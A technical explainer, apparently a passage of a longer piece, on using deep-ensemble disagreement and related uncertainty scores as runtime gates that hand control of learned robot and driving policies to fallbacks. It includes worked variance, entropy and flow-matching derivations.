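# Ensemble disagreement as a deployment gate for learned control policies

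## What is a deployment gate, and what does it need from a confidence signal?

A deployment gate is a rule that lets a machine carry out the action its learned controller has chosen only when some measure of uncertainty about that action is low enough. When the measure is too high, the machine stops, switches to a simpler controller, or waits for a person. Engineers want such rules because a neural network returns an output even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and that output looks much like any other. One possible measure is the disagreement among the actions proposed by a deep ensemble, which is a set of copies of the controller, each trained from a different random starting point. How far to rely on this disagreement depends on what the gate must use it for.

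### A policy, and a gate around it

The controller here is a policy, a learned function that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Robot arms are the clearest example. They are usually trained by imitation, as Agia (2026) describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. People steer a robot through many repetitions of a task, such as folding clothes or making coffee, and a neural network learns to reproduce their movements from the camera images. The resulting policies are capable, but a change in the lighting, the position of an object or the wording of an instruction can disrupt them. Agia argues that no amount of training data will cover every situation a robot eventually encounters in a home or a shop.

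*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy that folds a rope into a pretzel. The policy takes in camera images and the arm's position readings, and outputs a short sequence of movements. The arm performs the first few, then the policy computes a new sequence. To provoke failures, the researchers laid the rope out differently and twisted it around its own axis, which changes how it bends.

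Their monitor computes two scores at every step. One measures how unfamiliar the images are compared with those from successful runs. The other measures how scattered the movements are when the policy generates many candidates for the same observation. The monitor sums each score over the last few steps and raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds. For the pretzel, the team set these thresholds from only ten successful runs. When they judged each step in isolation instead of summing, most successful runs set off the alarm.

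A deployment gate is an alarm that triggers a fallback, so it needs a score, a threshold and a fallback. Let u(x) be the score on an observation x, τ the threshold, π(x) the policy's action and b(x) the fallback's action. The machine carries out π(x) if u(x) < τ, and b(x) otherwise. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) sets out this rule for an ensemble trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Each member estimates the long-run reward of an action. If the variance of those estimates is below the threshold, the system takes the action with the best average estimate. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over.

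A deployment gate differs from a decision to release a system. In November 2026 California regulators barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its software, Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. People made those decisions about a whole fleet, based on an accumulated record. A gate works on one observation at a time and leaves the rest of the operation running, so it needs different evidence. For a release, an average failure rate over the expected conditions may be enough. A policy that fails once in a hundred runs might well pass such a review, and the gate must then detect the failing run while it is still under way.

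### An early gate, from 2018

Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, built a gate with all three parts and tested it in simulation. Their fallback was a model predictive controller, which uses a physical model of the machine to calculate the best next moves 40 to 60 times a second. A neural network learned to imitate this controller and drove in its place as long as the network's uncertainty stayed low.

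They computed the score with dropout, a method related to ensembles that takes less compute. They switched off random connections inside one network, ran the same input through it repeatedly, and measured the spread of the answers. They also added a second output that the network learns to use to estimate the noise in the task itself.

Lee and colleagues found the threshold harder to set. Earlier work had set it by hand, and they wanted to learn it from rewards earned in trials. But the expert nearly always drives better than the learned policy, so simply maximizing reward leads to a threshold of zero, which puts the expert in control from the start. They therefore gave one point for every time step under the learned policy and a large bonus for finishing the task. The search then found thresholds between the values that led to success and those that led to failure. This is a sensible answer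 to the question they posed, but it probably leaves little safety margin if conditions are worse than in the trials.

In one test, a small car steered around a track at 5 metres per second using only camera images. When an unknown type of obstacle came into view, the uncertainty rose and the expert regained control in time to avoid it, but the team admitted that the rise came "far later than would be ideal". A score that correctly identifies dangerous moments is still of no use if it rises too late for the machine to act.

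### What changes when conditions change

Failures of this sort usually begin with distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions in training and in use. Two forms matter here, and they require very different things from a score.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right response to each input does not. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A network trained only on images from clear mornings used camera images to estimate how far the plane had strayed from the centreline. Twenty seconds into each run it started to rain, the estimates degraded at once, and the plane left the runway in all 20 runs. Rain does not change the plane's position, so the correct estimate for any given image stayed the same. But the images no longer resembled the training images,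 and a confidence score could detect that difference.

In a concept shift, the right response to the same input changes. For example, in another of Lee and colleagues' tests, a policy balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and partway through they cut the cart's mass from 1.0 to 0.3 or less. The policy receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, but not the mass. The same four numbers now require a different push, and nothing in the input shows the change when it happens. A score that depends only on the input can rise only after the wrong pushes have carried the cart into states that training did not cover. In these tests, that left the expert enough time to recover. If the inputs still resembled the training data throughout a concept shift, nothing would make the score rise.

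Eilers and colleagues make a similar distinction for controllers. A given state and action may lead to a different next state, as with the lighter cart, or a given state may produce a different observation, as with the rain.

### Which uncertainty a gate wants

Uncertainty can be aleatoric, arising from randomness or ambiguity in the task, or epistemic, arising from a lack of knowledge. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more relevant data. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has an ambiguous task. Its demonstrators did both, so its candidate movements scatter, even though either one is fine. A gate that closed whenever this happened would halt the robot during routine work. Eilers and colleagues point out that ensembles have the same problem, since well-trained members may differ wherever several actions are equally good.

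So a gate mainly needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, but randomness can cause damage too. On a surface where the wheels slip at random, caution makes sense however well the policy has learned to drive on it. Lee and colleagues include both kinds of uncertainty in their score.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. In the standard reference, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) warn against treating the two as absolute. Adding measurements, such as images from a second camera on the robot, can make some outcomes that looked random predictable in principle, but the model then needs more data to learn to predict them.

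The word "relevant" in the definition also matters, because more training data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a counterexample to the definition in many texts, which is that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more training data removes. Suppose inputs come in two types, A and B, and every training example is of type A, where the correct label is a fair coin flip. The label for type B is fixed by a hidden bit, and the A examples carry no information about that bit. More A examples would therefore leave the B label as uncertain as before, while a single B example would reveal it.

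### Why one network's confidence is not enough

The same example shows the problem with using a single network's output as a confidence signal. Two functions fit the training data equally well. Both give 50% for type A, but for type B one gives 0 and the other gives 1. A network that has learned to hedge perfectly between them outputs 50% for both types. Type A is random, like a coin toss, while type B has a definite answer that is not yet known. More knowledge would help only with type B, which the network's output cannot show. Young adds that this hedged predictor passes every calibration check, so the usual tests would not reveal the problem.

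An ordinary network trained once on the A examples won't necessarily give an uncertain output for type B. Its output depends on its design and its random starting weights, and could just as easily be 99%. That confidence comes from one function and gives no information about the others that would have fit the same data. Training several networks from different starting weights is an attempt to find some of those other functions.

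### Ranking, calibration and guarantees

People who call a confidence score "good" may mean any of three things, and a score can have one without the rest.

A confidence signal may rank risky cases above safe ones. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

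The signal may also be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the cases given a 10% risk of failure actually fails. Halving the scores would ruin this. A monitor that reports the average failure rate for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless as a gate. Calibration on familiar data is also little guarantee of calibration on other data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that calibrated models can still be confidently wrong under distribution shift.

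The score may instead come with a guarantee, which is a proven bound on some error rate. Römer and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out cases to limit the error rate as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones. Their bound covers false alarms on successful runs in familiar conditions. It cannot cover missed failures, because the team calibrated without any examples of failure. Sinha and colleagues did use examples of the shifted conditions, and their guarantee concerns safety itself. It holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score makes the machine resort to its fallback far too often.

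A gate that only opens and closes needs, above all, a signal that ranks moments by how dangerous they are. If dangerous and harmless moments get the same scores, no threshold will separate them. Calibration matters more when someone wants to weigh the probability of a failure against its consequences, and a guarantee on the error rate matters more when someone is accountable for it.

Once there is a threshold, the natural summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes let through. Plain accuracy flatters a lazy gate. If a policy fails in one run out of twenty, a gate that never closes is 95% accurate, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. The results of Römer and colleagues, averaged over five tasks, show the trade-off:

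| Rule for the alarm | Failures caught | Successes let through | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores over a varying threshold | 91% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Both scores over a threshold with the guarantee | 72% | 84% | 0.78 |
| Either score over a varying threshold | 100% | 5% | 0.53 |

The team's headline figures are in the first row, which uses a type of threshold that the guarantee does not cover. With a threshold that it does cover, the balanced accuracy is the same, but the monitor misses more than a quarter of the failures. It also raises its alarms later, on average 47% of the way through the time allowed for the task instead of 30%.

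*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) applies the same scheme to large pre-trained robot policies and reports an accuracy of 0.794 on nine simulated tasks. It sets thresholds from 20 runs per task, and its alarms again come 47% of the way through a run. The tasks are hard, with the policy succeeding between 30% and 70% of the time, but a monitor with this accuracy still raises false alarms and misses failures. How serious these errors are depends on what happens when the gate closes.

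### The fallback

A deployment gate helps only if the fallback it triggers is safe. Sinha and colleagues criticize earlier work for often assuming this, particularly when the fallback was to hand control to a human. They give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision becomes unreliable, which adds a hazard if the drone is over a road or a wood. To avoid this, they define a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can remain safe without the failed sensor, such as standing still on open ground. Even during normal flight, the controller chooses only moves from which it can still reach one of these states within a fixed number of steps.

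Human fallbacks are also limited by the number of people available to respond. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark along major roads, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. According to a passage of Waymo's account reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed responses. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. On an ordinary day, requests arrive one at a time from different streets and for different reasons. A shift that affects every car at once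 closes all the gates together, and a support team sized for an ordinary day cannot keep up with the requests.

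## How does a deep ensemble turn disagreement into an estimate of uncertainty?

The score that triggers the fallback can come from a deep ensemble, and the standard way of building one is simple. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. These networks learn a probability distribution over their weights, which usually makes them harder to build and slower to train.

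### The recipe

Each network must output a probability distribution instead of a single answer. Classifiers already do this. To predict a numerical quantity such as a steering angle, the network must output both a mean μ and a variance σ².

Training then minimizes the negative log-likelihood, a loss that is high when the network gives a low probability to the answer in the training data. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and a correct answer y, the loss is, up to a constant:

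½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

Suppose the predicted angle is off by 2 degrees. The loss is about 3.7 if the network predicts a variance of 0.5, 1.2 if it predicts 4, and 1.9 if it predicts 40. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted variance matches the network's typical squared error, and it rises if the network is overconfident or too cautious.

Engineers repeat this training M times, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5. Every member has the same architecture and trains on the full training set, but the random starting weights and the order of the examples differ. Because the members don't exchange information during training, they can train in parallel. In use, they all process the same input, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their distributions.

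Older ensemble methods trained each member on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that neural networks did worse when trained this way. They also tried adding inputs to the training data that were slightly altered to raise the loss. This helped in only some tests, and they treat it as optional.

Using five networks is a compromise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network mislabeled 22.2% of images, five averaged networks 19.1%, and ten 18.7%, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first five.

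A common shortcut is to train networks on squared error, without the variance output, and use the spread of their predictions as the only measure of uncertainty. The DeepMind team tried this on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and got worse uncertainty estimates than with a learned variance. The spread across members and the variance each member predicts measure different things, so a deep ensemble needs both.

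### Splitting the variance

For numerical outputs, the two parts add up exactly. If member m predicts mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is:

total = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average of the members' own variances and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, the variance of the members' means, is the disagreement and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

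Five ensemble members might see the same camera image and predict steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5 degrees, each with a variance of 0.5. The mean angle is 3 degrees, and the squared distances from it are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 4. Their average, 1.2, is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The aleatoric part is 0.5, so the total is 1.7, all in squared degrees. On a slippery road, the members might predict the same angles but each with a variance of 3. The total would rise to 4.2, but the disagreement would still be 1.2, so a gate that used only the disagreement would behave as before.

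The same example shows how rough an estimate from five members is. Without the member that predicted 5 degrees, the disagreement falls from 1.2 to 0.25, so a gate with its threshold at 1 would open. That member's prediction may reflect something real, or just a poor training run. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study from NVIDIA, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) put the typical sampling error of a standard deviation at about 35% for five members, under idealized assumptions. Five members may therefore be too few for a stable disagreement score, even if they are enough for a good average.

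Some software divides by M − 1 instead of M, which would turn 1.2 into 1.5. Either convention works, as long as the same one was used to set the threshold.

### Splitting the entropy

When a policy chooses among a few options, such as braking or continuing, it outputs a probability for each, and the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one option has probability 1. For two equally likely options it is 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

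The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the difference between the two is the disagreement:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

Statisticians call this difference the mutual information between the outcome and the model. It measures how much uncertainty about the outcome would fall, on average, if we knew which member was correct.

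Suppose one member gives braking a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each member's own prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.33 nats, and subtracting this from the total leaves about 0.37 nats of disagreement. If both members instead give braking a probability of 0.5, the average and total entropy are the same, but the disagreement is zero. In the first case, at least one member has learned something wrong, and more relevant data might show which. In the second, the members agree that braking and not braking are equally likely. The single hedging network in the previous section could not distinguish these cases.

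Mutual information can be too low for a gate to detect that members disagree about what to do. If the two members assign braking probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they would take opposite actions, yet the mutual information is only 0.02 nats. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as a known criticism of the measure, which stays low when members' predictions differ but are uncertain. One alternative averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another, over all pairs of members. This score is more sensitive, but it has no upper limit, so a single overconfident member can dominate it. If the members' probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.999 and 0.001, mutual information rises from 0.37 to 0.69, while the pairwise score rises from 0.88 to 3.4.

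### Why the copies differ at all

Networks can disagree even when they have the same design and training data. The usual explanation compares the loss to the height of a landscape, with one horizontal direction for every weight in the network. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill until it settles in a valley. The landscape has many valleys of about the same depth, and the starting point largely determines which one the network reaches.

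Two networks with different weights can behave identically, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) therefore compared both the weights and the predictions of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Snapshots from a single training run mostly gave the same labels, while networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy but disagreed on many more images.

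They also examined paths between two solutions. The straight path crosses a region of high loss, but the loss stays low along some curved paths. The predictions still change along these curved paths.

In another test, Fort and colleagues showed their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured the average divergence among five versions of a network, obtained in different ways:

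| Source of the five versions | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots of one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian noise in the main directions of recent weight changes | 0.087 |
| Independent Gaussian noise on each weight | 0.034 |

Adjusting the weights near one trained solution mostly produces variations on the same function. Training again from scratch helps find a substantially different one. Varying the starting weights and the order of the training examples both contributed to the diversity, but the starting weights contributed more.

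Even networks trained in separate runs disagree less than they could. In a ten-class task, two networks that each label 90% of images correctly should disagree on about 19% of images if their mistakes are unrelated. Fort and colleagues derived this upper limit and found that real ensembles fall short of it. Their members sometimes make the same mistake, and so agree on those images.

### Two readings of the spread

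The landscape explains where the disagreement comes from. It does not settle what quantity the disagreement estimates, and there are two main answers.

A Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before any data are observed. Updating the prior on the data gives a posterior, which favours weights that explain the data well. An ideal prediction would average over the whole posterior, but nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats the ensemble as an approximation to the posterior that divides all the probability equally among the solutions found by training. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that this can be a better approximation than explicitly Bayesian methods give, because those methods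 often explore only one region of low-loss weights.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) goes further and treats the averaging as exact, under a prior learned from the data during training. But that prior is also a set of point masses, so the approximation is now in the prior instead of the posterior. The prior gives zero probability to every other parameter setting, so the ensemble's uncertainty can't include them.

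Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their deep ensemble method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis is correct and spreads weight across several only until the data identify it, whereas an ensemble may combine several imperfect models into a better one. Wilson and Izmailov reply that a deep ensemble, like a Bayesian average, collapses towards one answer as data accumulate.

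In the frequentist view, which needs no prior, uncertainty is how much a prediction would vary if someone repeated the whole process of collecting data and training a network. Some of that variation comes from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The rest comes from which examples happened to be in the training set. A deep ensemble changes the seed and keeps the data fixed, so it can measure only the variation due to the seed.

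To estimate how much mutual information comes from the training data and how much from the random seed, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, randomly reweighted the training examples to imitate new datasets and trained an ensemble on each version. The part due to the data was 21% as large as the part due to the seed on CIFAR-10 and 50% on ImageNet, both sets of everyday photographs. It was 42% as large on a set of news articles and 55% on a set of skin images with only 900 training examples. An ordinary ensemble's disagreement was 83% to 94% as large as the seed part and ranked the test cases in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.96.

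Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger share of epistemic uncertainty. However, the proof that their combined estimate is correct assumes plentiful data and a network that can represent the true probabilities exactly, and they concede that such assumptions can be unrealistic for deep networks. The high correlations are between the ensemble's estimate and only the part of that uncertainty due to the random seed, so they do not establish that the ensemble ranks cases correctly by total epistemic uncertainty.

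Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, consider the same omission more serious. They drew 20 separate datasets from an artificial curve with known noise, taken from earlier work, and trained ten networks on each as a reference for the full variation. A ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset gave a lower estimate than this reference, as did every other method they tested, including ensembles trained on resampled data. For safety-critical uses, they advise treating any such estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty, partly because none of these variances includes an error that all the networks share.

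### What a gate may conclude

Under the Bayesian reading, the five steering predictions would give roughly a 20% probability that the best angle is near 5 degrees. A gate could weigh that probability against the harm of a wrong turn. But the 20% comes from giving every member the same weight, whether or not the data support them all equally. Five equally weighted members can also only produce probabilities in steps of 20%. Basing a safety calculation on such a figure without checking it against real outcomes would be unwise.

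The frequentist reading supports a weaker claim, that about one training run in five produces a policy that steers near 5 degrees here. On this reading, high disagreement means that the action depends on the random seed. Low disagreement means that another run on the same data would probably have produced a similar action, which gives some reassurance about the training procedure but none about the data.

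This second reading also applies to a single member. If the machine carries out the average of all five angles, that average would vary from one ensemble to the next with about a fifth of the variance of a single member's angle. The spread therefore overstates the effect of the seed on the action, and it omits the effects of the data and of mistakes the members share.

On either reading, high disagreement is a good reason to close a gate, but low disagreement is a much weaker reason to open one, because that also requires assuming that the members would not all be wrong together. Wrongly opening the gate is the worse error because it lets a dangerous action through.

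Results from Tangsali and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's spread can be much too small, even in familiar conditions. Their networks predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of a car, replacing a slow simulation. For cars of the body style used in training, a five-member ensemble's errors were about three times as large as its spread implied, and its 95% intervals contained 68% of the true values. The members did not output a variance, so the spread was the ensemble's only estimate of its error.

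The team then widened the intervals by a fixed factor for each predicted quantity, fitted on 100 other cars, which raised the coverage to 95%. This didn't change the ranking, which matters more to a gate. Across the surface of a car, the correlation between the ranks of spread and error was 0.55 with or without the correction. The spread is therefore useful, but many large errors still have unremarkable scores.

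### The cost, and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of M members needs M times the training, storage and computation of a single network. Parallel hardware shortens the wait without reducing the total. The NVIDIA study compared this cost with two alternatives on the same task:

| Method | Networks trained | Networks stored | Evaluations per input | Sampling error of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
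| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 | about 35% |
| Dropout | 1 | 1 | 20 | about 16% |
| Distance-based output layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

Dropout, the method in the 2018 gate, takes little compute to train, but in this comparison it needed four times as many evaluations per input as the ensemble. At 50 decisions a second, 20 evaluations in sequence leave one millisecond for each. This may be no problem for a small network on a fast chip, but a large robot policy could be too slow. The extra evaluations reduce sampling error, but this is less of an advantage than it seems, because they measure the variation around one solution more steadily without adding the other solutions that separate training runs would find. Gillis and Trappenberg also point out that the dropout rate is difficult to set because it controls both how strongly training restrains the network and how large the uncertainty appears.

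Perturbing the weights of a trained network has the same limitation, as the divergences on house numbers showed, but it can still improve an ensemble. Fort and colleagues got better results by averaging several perturbed versions of every member than by using ensembling or perturbation alone.

Other methods share most of the weights among the members. In a sub-ensemble, which *probly* (2026) includes in its benchmark, the members share every layer except the last. BatchEnsemble keeps one shared weight matrix per layer and gives every member two short vectors that rescale it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five independent members need 5 million weights, and BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million.

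The saving is large, but the members may hardly differ. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) found that the members were nearly identical in a test on handwritten digits, and that the method's accuracy and uncertainty estimates closely matched those of a single network. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for tabular data and time series, where the estimates ranked cases usefully by difficulty. A policy that works from camera images is closer to the digit test. Before relying on such an ensemble, engineers could at least check how often its members disagree.

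Distance measures need only one network, evaluated once per input. They score a new input by how far the network's internal features for it are from those for the training data, with a higher score for a greater distance. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the best of these methods as equal to deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the NVIDIA study, the ensemble was better at recognizing an unfamiliar car body, but the distance-based layer ranked errors better within each car.

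A distance score also measures something different from ensemble disagreement. It can rise for a strange image on which every member would agree, which makes it a useful second check. But it may stay low for a familiar-looking input to which the training data allow several responses, even though the members might disagree. It will also stay low if the network has learned to ignore whatever makes an input unusual, because the input's features will then resemble those of the training data.

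## What should be compared when the members are controllers?

The steering angles in the previous section represented a single decision. A controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one affects what it observes next. This changes what disagreement among the members means and gives engineers a choice of what to compare: the members' actions, their estimates of long-run reward, their predictions of the next state, or the probability distributions they draw actions from.

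### Decisions in sequence

A controller's errors change the inputs it receives next, whereas a classifier's error on one photograph does not affect the next photograph. For example, a car that steers one degree off course at 5 metres per second is about 9 centimetres to the side after a second, and its camera then shows a slightly different view of the road. If the training data contained few such views, the next action is likely to be worse, which takes the car further from the views it was trained on. Small errors can compound in this way into a failure even though no single action looked wrong.

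Uncertainty scores also differ when a policy is in control. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict the movements of a simulated robot arm and the cube it lifts. The prediction error was about 5 to 10 times as high during continuous operation as on separately sampled moments from earlier runs, although nothing about the arm or the cube had changed. A threshold based on those samples set off the alarm on more than 98% of time steps in normal operation, so the team used a continuous run of 300 steps to set a new threshold.

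The size of a disagreement also may not reflect how much the outcomes differ. Two members whose steering differs by 2 degrees at a fork may end up on different roads. Members that reach for a cup along different arcs may be far apart on the way but still grasp it identically. Recent robot policies make such plans easier to compare because they output a chunk, a sequence of future actions. SmolVLA, a compact policy that several of the studies below use, outputs 50 actions of seven numbers each, so comparing two members means comparing two lists of 350 numbers.

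### Left or right of an obstacle

Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle with clear road on both sides. Half the members steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right. The variance of their actions is 400 squared degrees, which would close almost any gate, although every member chose a safe action. The average action is 0 degrees, which would send the car into the obstacle.

Closing the gate is correct if the car would otherwise carry out the average action, but it is a false alarm if the car would carry out one member's action. Using one member is the better design here, provided that the same member stays in control. If control switched between members at every step, the car might turn left, then right, and still reach the obstacle.

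Now suppose that every member chooses left or right at random with equal probability. Actions drawn from two different members will be 40 degrees apart half the time, but so will two actions drawn from the same member, because all the members have learned the same distribution. This spread is aleatoric. As in the braking example, mutual information separates the two situations. It is 0.69 nats when each member is committed to one side and zero when every member chooses at random.

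A policy that outputs a single angle and trains on squared error would do worse than either. If half its demonstrators steered 20 degrees left and half steered 20 degrees right, an output of 0 degrees would have an average squared error of 400, against 800 for either angle that the drivers used. Every member would therefore learn to steer straight ahead, so they would all agree. To avoid this, many robot policies learn a distribution that can represent several separate options.

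### Four things to compare

Comparing actions is simplest, since it needs only the policies' outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), which shares a lead author with the rope-folding monitor, tests a version that draws several chunks from each policy and averages the distances between chunks from different policies. For two members committed to opposite sides of the obstacle, this distance is 40 degrees. For two that each choose a side at random, it is 20 degrees, when it should be zero. One remedy is to subtract the average distance between two actions from the same member, which would change the scores to 40 and 0 degrees. Even then, the score gives a centimetre of difference the same weight in empty space as beside a glass.

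Comparing value estimates, as the gate of Eilers and colleagues does, handles the obstacle better. If every member assigns a value of 10 to left and right and −100 to straight ahead, the members agree, and averaging their estimates still ranks straight ahead last. Members disagree only where their estimates of future reward differ. But policies trained purely by imitation have no value estimates, and value estimates won't reflect a hazard that the reward omits. Choosing the action with the highest estimate also favours actions whose value the networks have overestimated. These actions are often rare or absent in the training data, and members trained on the same data may share the error.

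A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The members of an ensemble of these models might all predict that steering left takes the car past the obstacle on the left, even when other actions are also safe. They disagree where the data contain little about an action's consequences. They may also agree, correctly, that an action will cause a crash, so a gate based on their disagreement needs a separate way to recognize dangerous states.

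Comparing whole action distributions removes the false alarm when members choose at random, but not when they are committed to different sides, because then their distributions differ. The comparison is also hard to compute, because a modern robot policy can draw a chunk of actions quickly but takes far longer to calculate the probability of a given chunk. Römer and colleagues found a way to avoid that calculation for policies that use flow matching.

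### How flow matching produces an action

Flow matching turns random noise into an action in small steps. For training, the computer takes an action x₁ from a demonstration and a random point x₀ from a bell-shaped distribution, and draws a straight line between them. A number s between 0 and 1 marks the position on the line:

xₛ = (1 − s) x₀ + s x₁

A point that covers the line in one unit of time has velocity x₁ − x₀. The network receives xₛ, s and the robot's observation, and learns to predict this velocity by minimizing the squared error. Many lines to different actions pass through the same point, so the network learns their average velocity there, uₛ(x). The averages at all points form a velocity field.

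To produce an action, the policy starts from fresh noise, moves a short distance at the predicted velocity, and repeats, often ten times. At the obstacle, the first step heads for the middle, because the noise could still become either action. Later, most lines through a point slightly to the left end in left turns, so the predicted velocity there points further left. The network still averages directions at each point, but it doesn't average finished actions, so the policy can end on either side.

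### From mutual information to velocities

Let pᵢ be the action distribution of member i, and p̄ the average over M members. The mutual information can be written as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the members from p̄:

I = (1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The average distribution p̄ is awkward to work with. By Jensen's inequality, the divergence from an average of distributions is never more than the average divergence from each of them, so

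I ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

It remains to find the divergence between two members, 1 and 2. Both start from the same noise distribution, so their divergence is zero at s = 0, and the final divergence is the sum of all the changes on the way. Probability only moves along the flow and never appears or disappears. Römer and colleagues combine this conservation law with integration by parts to get the rate of change:

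d/ds KL = E[(u¹ − u²) · (∇log p¹ − ∇log p²)]

Here E is the average over points generated by member 1, and ∇log p is the direction in which the logarithm of the probability density rises fastest. In flow matching, this gradient follows directly from the velocity:

∇log pₛ(x) = (s uₛ(x) − x) / (1 − s)

If we subtract the gradients of the two members at the same point, x cancels and leaves s/(1 − s) times the difference in velocity. Substituting this into the rate of change and adding up from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

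KL(p¹ ‖ p²) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u¹ₛ(xₛ) − u²ₛ(xₛ)‖² ds

The formula gives the correct result in a simple case. Suppose both members have normal distributions of steering angles with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the starting noise, and means Δ apart. Their velocities then differ by Δ(1 − s)/(1 − 2s + 2s²) at every point, and the integral is Δ²/2, the standard result for the KL divergence between two such distributions.

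Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) replaces the integral with a sum over the policy's N steps. The computer runs member i from random noise and, at each point on its path, also evaluates the velocity of member j. The score averages the weighted squared differences over all pairs of different members:

VFD = 1/(M(M − 1)N) · Σ_{i≠j} Σₛ s/(1 − s) · E‖vᵢ(xₛ) − vⱼ(xₛ)‖²

The v's are the velocities that the trained networks predict, and the points xₛ lie on the path of member i. With ten steps, the last evaluation is at s = 0.9, so the weight s/(1 − s) rises from 0 to 9 and avoids s = 1, where it would be infinite. In the bell-curve example, the ten-step sum gives 0.498Δ² instead of 0.5Δ².

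Römer and colleagues mostly use two members, since each is a full robot policy. To save time while the robot is running, they follow only the path of the policy in control and compare velocities at four points. On a fast graphics card, this added 89 milliseconds to the 170 the policy needs to plan a chunk. The robot then carries out one second of that chunk.

### What the score gains and loses

The formula is exact for ideal velocity fields, which trained networks only approximate. The bound can also be very loose, because pairwise divergence, unlike mutual information, has no upper limit. If one member steers 20 degrees left and the other 20 degrees right, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree, VFD is 40²/2 = 800. If both choose a side at random, VFD is zero. The method therefore solves the obstacle problem only when each member chooses at random. Members trained on demonstrations of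 both turns should usually learn both, which makes it less common for them to commit to opposite sides, but the score does not prevent it.

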